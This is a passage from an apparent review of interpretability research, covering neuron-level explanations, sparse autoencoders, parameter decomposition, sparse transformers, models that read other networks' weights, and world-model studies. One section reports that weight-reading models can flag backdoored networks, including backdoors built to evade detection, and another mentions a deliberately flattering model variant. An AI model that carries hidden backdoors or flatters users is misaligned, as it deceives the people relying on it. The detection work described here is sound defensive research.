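Goodfire published the technical results in November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons called experts. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single computational role or one that far outweighed the rest. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. They studied a different model from the one behind the 90% estimate, so their results don't test that number directly.

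AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to predict where each neuron would be active. It distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because the description "Colorado" would separate a passage about Denver from most random text even if the neuron responded to the whole American West. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

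The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 23 models, each held to the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, explaining one token the largest model predicts could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of labels.

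The post also notes that Tigges and colleagues did not cut neurons from one expert that is active for every token. If that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons.

Other work has supported the study of individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled,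 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promoted the word "John". Their work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so its funder has a stake in Goodfire too.

However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the main directions of variation across many neurons explained the network more completely and clearly than single neurons did. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this result doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim that newer architectures are more legible.

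### What would decide it

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one job. The "John" neuron has one job if judged by its output and two if judged by its inputs. To settle this, researchers would need to fix the criterion in advance and have people who don't know the hypothesis apply it to randomly chosen neurons. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% claim.

Such a study also needs a control. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and standard statistics linked "activity" in the scans to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If the judges also found one main job for 90% of random directions in a model's activations, the result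 for neurons would mean little. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline in their study of computational roles.

Retraining the model from different random starting weights could distinguish the two explanations more directly. If superposition groups features only because they rarely interfere, the unrelated features that share a neuron should often differ from run to run. If neurons develop by recursive generalization, the features that share a neuron should be related in every run, and copies of the model saved during training should show one of a neuron's jobs developing out of another.

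The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should be judged by how well it works on unfamiliar inputs, and suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, and on patterns the model can learn only from the prompt. A description that holds for encyclopaedia articles might fail on all of these.

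Tigges and colleagues' 73% figure applies to replacing one neuron at a time. Replacing a whole layer, and then several, with activations predicted from the descriptions would test whether the descriptions still account for the model's behaviour when their errors can add up.

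## How much can current methods recover from the weights of language models?

Researchers have replaced whole layers of language models with simpler stand-ins and measured how much of the models' ability remains. Most of these stand-ins explain the activations for one text at a time, while newer methods are meant to explain the weights.

### Methods that explain activations

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reproduce a layer's activations through a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which must be zero for any one input. If the layer stores its features in superposition, each number in the list should ideally track one feature. A transcoder uses the same kind of list to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can take the layer's place. In circuit tracing, researchers put transcoders into a model, run a prompt and graph the features that contributed most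 to the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of weights.

These methods succeed if replacing part of the model with a version that has few active features barely raises the model's loss. In one test on GPT-4, researchers passed a single layer's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training computation, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

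The features also depend on how many the researcher allows. When allowed more, a sparse autoencoder or transcoder tends to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In the extreme, it could learn a separate feature for every training example. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small model, nearly all the features were in use at both sizes.

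A stand-in can also reach the right output in a different way from the layer it replaces. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues add in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that circuit tracing doesn't fully explain why attention picks out particular words. The general connections it finds between features are so noisy that researchers have to make a separate graph for each prompt. Méloux and colleagues warn that some methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

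### Splitting weight matrices into parts

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whose core team worked at Goodfire, developed a method that works on the weights themselves. Adversarial parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part is the outer product of two lists of numbers, u and v. Given activations x, the part multiplies u by the dot product of v with x and adds the result to the matrix's output. So v determines what the part responds to and u determines what it contributes. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

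A matrix can be split into rank-one parts in infinitely many ways, and the split into singular modes is only one of them. The method searches for a split in which the model needs only a few parts to process any one token. It can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows it to separate computations on features in superposition.

To find such a split, Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts together with a second network, which uses the model's activations to give each part an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. A penalty on the total importance pushes most of these values to 0. The training aims to keep the model's predictions nearly unchanged when any combination of parts with importance 0 is removed or weakened by any amount, while parts with importance 1 stay at full strength.

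This condition is much stricter than a test that only removes all the unneeded parts at once. Suppose one part raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so both count as needed. The condition also rules out a split that invents a separate part for every training example and marks it as needed only there. Such a split could reproduce every output and reveal nothing about the model, but it fails the condition because leaving some of the other parts in place would ruin the output.

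If a model has 10,000 parts and needs 200 of them for a token, there are more than 10²⁹⁰⁰ ways to keep or remove the others. Training therefore samples random combinations and uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging ones, which gives the method its name. Another penalty discourages parts that the model needs on many tokens. Without it, one part can serve two unrelated functions, one for positive dot products and one for negative, like the two poles of a neuron.

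Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, leaving out the word vectors, which account for more than half of those weights. The split allowed up to 38,912 parts but used about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. A stricter count, which included only parts active at least once per million tokens, gave 6,500 to 7,000. That count stayed about the same when the researchers halved, doubled or quadrupled the maximum number of parts, so the method seems to avoid feature splitting.

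The 205 parts for an average token contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million weights in the matrices. The full list of 10,000 parts is not much more compact than the matrices, since it contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices the parts come from.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts in place. The last column gives the share of training computation the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

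| Parts in place | Loss | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The percentages fall steeply because most of the improvement in loss comes early in training. Keeping only the needed parts raises perplexity from about 15 to between 19 and 20.

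The split does much worse against a deliberate search for damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. The divergence was 0.83 after a search of 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps. If the original model were certain of a word, the altered model would give that word a probability of 44% at the first divergence, 2% at the second and effectively zero at the third.

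Some supposedly unneeded parts therefore matter a great deal in combination. The researchers don't aim for complete robustness, because a long enough search can exploit tiny effects of inactive parts that would almost never matter in practice. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough.

The new method gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, for the same number of active pieces. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the transcoders, too, to preserve the model's final output.

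### A pronoun and an emoticon

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts of the model responsible for this prediction. When they required only that the chosen parts produce the prediction by themselves, they found six, which formed two neat paths. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other responds to the verb and favours a pronoun. With only these six parts, the model gave "her" a probability of 89.5%, higher than the complete model's.

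The six parts are a misleading explanation. When the researchers searched for harmful combinations of the other parts to put back, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. They attribute this drop to paths that favour other words and that the six parts do not suppress. When they required the set of parts to withstand such searches, they got 150 parts, and the probability could still fall to 44.3%. The researchers traced the two main paths but did not try to understand all 150 parts.

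For "The prince lost", the same procedure found 160 parts, 95 of which appeared at the same positions for the princess. Without the robustness requirement, it again found six. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with the prince's six parts, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it uses the male pronoun by default.

The method can also describe attention, which transcoders handle poorly. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, and most of the parts are spread over more than one head. A pair of parts active on almost every token makes several heads attend to recent words. Another pair links forms of "to be" and similar verbs to an earlier "it", as in "it is unusual", though sometimes the "it" is an unrelated one in an earlier sentence.

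Each of these graphs shows how strongly one part of the model influenced another on a particular prompt. Nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone, so the graphs only partly explain the algorithm.

If the parts are meaningful, changing one should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a part that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". To make the model produce surprised faces, they replaced the part's u with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The edit worked and needed no training examples, but it also changed other predictions.

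For comparison, they trained small adjustments to the same matrix in the conventional way. With 947 examples, training gave a better trade-off between producing the "o" and leaving other predictions alone than the hand edit did. With ten examples, it did better only on the text around the emoticons. The researchers deliberately picked an easy case, in which the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons.

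### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks to be easier to read. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network is less likely to spread a feature over many neurons.

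They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer, with every other unit frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit's units badly damaged performance, so the rest of the network could not do the task without them.

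One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, which is OpenAI's example of a rule that nobody gives the model. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections. Near the input, one neuron is active on an opening quotation mark of either kind, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark comes next. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections, including those outside the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are hopeful that researchers could find such a circuit without knowing the task.

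A different circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, lower than the 0.1 from one open bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would misclassify a long nested list as flat, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same error. Correctly predicting an error on inputs outside the original task is stronger evidence for their reading of the circuit than a plausible description would be.

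Most of what these networks do remains unexplained. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day for each. The units in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the description have another 1,217. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

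To study an ordinary model, researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with connections that translate each model's activations into the other's. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

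*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a design that predicts text as well as a conventional one. Each of its detectors has a value v between 0 and 1, and training penalises v(1 − v) to push the value towards one end or the other. The average penalty is

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the average of v. A detector that is fully on for half the inputs and off for the rest has a penalty of 0, but so does one that is always off. Training often chose constants, which carry no information, until Oskin added a penalty for too little variation. In the resulting model, 78% of the detectors in the feed-forward layers were decisive and sensitive to context. Only about half had outputs that corresponded to a recognisable category of words, so a clean signal did not guarantee a name for it.

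### Can words describe a single weight?

Even in a sparse circuit, researchers usually label the neurons before interpreting the connections. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a single weight's role could be described across all kinds of text. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave the surrounding passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules in Python. Each rule classifies any token by whether the weight matters there.

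They scored each rule by removing a weight and then restoring it only on some tokens. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it only on digits leaves a rise of 0.00004, the rule "digits" recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere except on digits leaves a rise of 0.00038, the opposite rule recovers 5%. The score is the lower of 90% and 95% (100% − 5%), so it is 90%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The limit is needed because a rule that applied to every token would score 100%.

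The researchers used four models: a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse model and an ordinary one trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million weights. The table gives the share of nonzero weights for which a rule passed. To pass the strictest test, a rule had to do well on average over ten further samples of text, by a margin too large to be noise.

| Model | Same text as the rule (%) | New text (%) | Strictest test (%) |
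|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the figure for sparse models as 12 to 31%, which doesn't match any column of these results. On the strictest test, 85 to 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable description, and almost no weights in the ordinary models have one. The weights with descriptions tend to matter more. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal had the largest effects passed.

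Some rules are simple. One weight in the Python model matters for the keywords *import* and *from*. Separate weights handled one-, two- and three-digit numbers in a neuron that seemed just to detect numbers. A weight that helps close quoted text needed a more complicated rule. When the rule could refer only to the current token, its best score was −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes the text. Allowing the rule to refer back eight tokens raised the score to 0.83.

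Some of the unexplained weights may therefore have a clear role that these rules can't express, such as responding to phrases about people. Even a successful rule only predicts when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

### Language models that read weights

A language model could take in a whole network and answer questions about it, instead of inspecting one weight at a time. Earlier systems predicted simple properties, such as accuracy, from a network's weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing field that treats published weights as data for other models.

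In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to read transformers with about 2,000 weights. They first tested whether the larger model could calculate what a small transformer would output. It received a new transformer at every training step, so memorising answers would not help.

At first the reader found a shortcut. It had to calculate the output of a block that adds a correction to its input h:

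output = h + correction

The weights affect only the correction. The reader's accuracy got stuck at 45%, and Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier using h alone scored 45.1%. The reader had also learned to ignore the weights. They fixed this by splitting the calculation into five passes. The reader learned to multiply by one matrix at a time, while ordinary code handled the nonlinear steps and combined the results. Accuracy on unseen transformers then reached 99%.

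In a second experiment, they trained readers to answer questions about faults, such as whether a network had inactive neurons, and then tested them on networks with backdoors, which are hidden responses to particular triggers in the input. Although the training included no backdoors, a reader gave a network with a standard backdoor a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did so 81% of the time across four kinds of backdoor, including some designed to escape detection. The strongest statistical detector they tried did slightly better than the reader on standard backdoors but worse than guessing on faint ones.

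When the reader is set to catch 94% of standard backdoors, it also flags 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one.

A reader that had first learned to simulate networks scored 73% at detecting backdoors, compared with 81% for one that had not. Detection therefore seems to depend mostly on recognising unusual statistics in the weights, and much less on working through the network's computation. The readers' answers also don't describe what the backdoor does.

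### Reading without special training

In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked it to identify, repair and write networks. They called this weight-space programming. The model correctly named the game that each of their four game-playing networks played. However, the researchers made only a few attempts at most tasks and reported no controls for guessing.

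*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks and with grading rules fixed in advance. Claude identified all ten untrained networks as untrained and named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts. It also distinguished a flattering version of a small Gemma model from an honest one in all six attempts, which would happen by guessing once in 64 times.

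Claude did much worse on questions about training data. Kundu showed it the middle layers of three small language models trained on Python, English, and Japanese written in Latin letters. In all 15 attempts, Claude's answer included the attention head that copies earlier text, which Kundu had identified by measurement, but it said the training data was English every time. For networks trained on simple control problems, 47 of 56 answers named the standard problem that matched the network's number of inputs and outputs. Claude could see those numbers without interpreting the weights.

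In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found the same weakness when Claude Opus 5.5 read image networks with about 125,000 weights. Claude recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it gave the same answer for three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It also said that a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy had been trained on animal photographs.

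Ahmed then moved the outputs for CIFAR-10's vehicles to positions that normally belong to animals. Claude still correctly found that the outputs formed two groups, but it named the classes according to their usual order, so every pair it interpreted was wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude still suggested CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Claude could evidently find structure in the last layer, but it named the classes from its memory of CIFAR-10. Most of these tests were single runs, and Claude had no tools to compute with the weights.

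Successful edits don't establish how much a model understands either. Kundu let Claude edit Qwen3.5-0.8B after up to 50 runs on batches of practice problems, and Qwen's score on a set of mathematics questions rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. Takehi and colleagues had earlier reported a rise from 7.9% to 48.1%, and traced the low initial score to loops that continued until the model ran out of space.

All of Claude's edits changed the last stage of the model. They made its choice of words more random and adjusted the scores it gave to "Wait" and to the marker that ends its reasoning. The added randomness alone raised the model's overall score to about 21%. On a Gemma model that rarely looped, no edit helped. Claude had found a useful repair, but the improvement doesn't show that Claude understood how the model does mathematics.

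Length is another obstacle to reading weights as text. Kundu's most compact three-decimal format used 2.63 tokens per weight. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B would take more than a trillion tokens. In the Gemma experiment, Claude instead examined about 100 million weights through a Python session, so what it could discover depended on which calculations it ran.

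## Do the weights hold a model of the world or a set of shortcuts?

Claude named CIFAR-10's classes by their usual order, which worked until Ahmed moved the outputs. Trained networks can fail similarly when more than one pattern fits the training data. A shortcut, such as the bright pixel that Dragutinović and colleagues added to their digits, predicts well on the training data but fails when conditions change. Here, a network has a world model if it tracks the hidden state of whatever produced its data, such as the position on a game board, and uses that state to make predictions.

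### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained image networks on chest X-rays from two hospitals. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. The team measured how often a network scored an X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without, which guessing would do half the time.

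The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Sorting the New York and Maryland X-rays by hospital, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861. A network can easily recognise the hospital because X-rays from different hospitals differ in details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct more than 99.9% of the time.

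They also resampled the training data to change how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the two rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. When one rate was ten times the other, its score rose at those hospitals but not in Indiana. Testing only on new X-rays from the training hospitals could not reveal the problem, because the shortcut worked on them too.

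### A board reconstructed from lists of moves

The best-known evidence for a world model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player needs to know what is on the other squares to tell whether a move is legal.

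Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, one token per square. The network received no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the network had simply memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. A network trained on the rest made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

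They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Linear probes misclassified more than 20%.

Linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled the squares by colour. Othello-GPT predicts moves for each player in turn, so the discs of the player about to move are black on one turn and white on the next. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work well if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found the same even in a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

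To test whether the network uses the board encoded in its activations, Li and colleagues edited that board. They applied gradient descent to the activations instead of the weights, until the probe read one chosen disc as the opposite colour. Later layers can retrieve the old board from the activations at earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer up to the last. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board. Freeborn (2026) stresses in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that this worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Memorised associations between moves would not explain that result.

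Editing Othello-GPT's internal board shows that the network uses it, but not how the network keeps it up to date. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites research that describes the network's computations as "bags of heuristics". One such heuristic might turn the disc on D4 whenever a player who already has a disc on E4 plays C4. With enough rules like this, a network could keep an accurate board without a general procedure for turning discs.

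### Do separately trained networks agree?

If networks recover the structure behind their data, different networks trained on the same game should represent it in similar ways. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers then looked for a linear map that would turn one network's activations into another's, and the aligned activations were very similar. Some of the maps were learned without any matched pairs of activations, and Yuan and Søgaard report up to 99% accuracy for this approach.

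The networks were less reliable when they had to produce two moves in a row. Their error rates ranged from 2.8% to 6.2%, whereas independent errors at the one-move rate would give less than 0.2%.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some train on images and others on text. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and checked whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

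Later tests partly support the idea. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the vectors that one model assigns to texts into those of another without any paired examples, so the two sets of vectors probably have something in common. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, found that common measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size, regardless of what they have learned. When the measures were corrected for this, items still had similar neighbours in different networks, but most of the apparent similarity in overall layout disappeared.

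Agreement between networks also doesn't show that they have learned the intended regularity. Two detectors trained on the New York and Maryland X-rays would probably both learn to tell which hospital an X-ray came from.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, asked whether a transformer could learn a street map from directions alone. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of moves, such as N or SW, through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. Nearly every next move the networks predicted was legal. For new pairs of origin and destination, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

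Legal moves can be weak evidence that a network has a model of the board. In one variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination are in the same state, so the same continuations are legal after both. Their compression score measures how well a network's predictions follow this rule. Their distinction score measures how well the network identifies continuations that are legal after one route but not after another in a different state.

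They also forced the taxi to take detours. At each move, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal move it had ranked lowest, making sure the taxi could still reach its destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
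| Shortest, with random changes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

A perfect map would score 1 on both measures and produce only valid routes. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the third network's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Scattered mistakes alone would not explain this, because adding errors to correct routes at the network's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

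The same tests separated two Othello networks that had both done well on earlier tests. The network trained on random games scored well on compression and distinction and coped with detours, while the one trained on championship games scored poorly on both and failed as soon as detours began. In another test, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues fixed where all three people sat, but it scored only 0.21 on compression.

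In both Othello and Manhattan, random data gave better results than purposeful data. Random moves reach positions that a good player or driver would avoid. But the random datasets were also much larger (in Manhattan, 4.7 billion tokens of random walks versus 120 million of shortest routes), so these comparisons don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

### A good map with a lost driver

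Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the network trained on random walks did have an accurate map. They averaged its activations at each intersection to get a direction for that intersection. These directions let them identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the one for another intersection beside the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the move that led from the new position to the destination. It chose that move in 8% of cases when they used random intersections instead, and never without the edit. The network also encodes streets. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, when the researchers added an intersection's direction and then supplied a move, the direction for the correct next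 intersection grew more than any other.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the tangled map to superposition. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions. When a ride has already taken many moves but is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and interference can give a different intersection the stronger signal. The network may then output a move that is legal at that other intersection but not at the real one. The training data contained few such situations because training rides typically started nine moves from their destination. Half of the rides used to draw the map were at least 32 moves long.

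When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of rides with no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on their version of the detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so the weak signal explains only some of the detour failures.

Their results also cast doubt on the compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The network went wrong later, during difficult continuations.

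This reply doesn't apply to the other two networks. By the same standard, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on altered shortest routes. Both networks failed on almost every detour. The network that found the shortest route 97% of the time therefore had a poor map, as Vafa and colleagues had concluded.

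### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the masses of the two bodies and shrinks with the square of the distance between them:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of positions. The network predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, expecting that it would need few examples if it had already learned the law.

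The model's predictions of the force were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by those predictions, and it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses and positions, so the search method didn't cause the wrong formulas.

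In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, with random starting numbers, so neighbouring intervals started out no more alike than distant ones. Training only partly corrected this, and a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds in the learned numbers.

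Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors accumulated until the predicted planets flew off or fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust, and it then predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used tokens.

Even so, Newton's force appeared clearly only when they limited how far back the network could look. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

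next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The two known positions give the planet's location and velocity, and gravity gives its acceleration, so predicting the next position requires no earlier ones. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1 towards the sun, so with an interval of 0.2 the acceleration term moves it by 0.04.

They trained networks that could use either the last two positions or the last 100. They then measured how well linear probes could read different quantities from the activations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

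| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to have fitted an ellipse to the whole path and extended it, as Kepler might have done. Its long-range predictions were more accurate because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Lowering the loss therefore favoured the less fundamental law. The ellipse holds for every planet in the data, so it isn't a shortcut like the hospital markers. But if a spacecraft fires its engine, an ellipse fitted to its whole path no longer predicts where it will go, while a rule based on gravity and the last two positions works again once the engine stops.

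Liu and colleagues showed only that probes can read the force. They did not edit the network's encoding of it or repeat Vafa and colleagues' test on a new task. Their simulations kept the sun's mass fixed, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position. No one has yet tested whether a network with a short memory would recover the full law, including the masses.

Freeborn trained networks on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which Kepler had used. A network trained to predict the planet's position in the sky from the date captured its apparent motion but gave no description of an orbit. A second system had an elliptical orbit around the sun built in and learned only the details. It found an eccentricity (a measure of how far an orbit departs from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that the built-in assumption supplied part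 of Kepler's insight.

### The same picture from different weights

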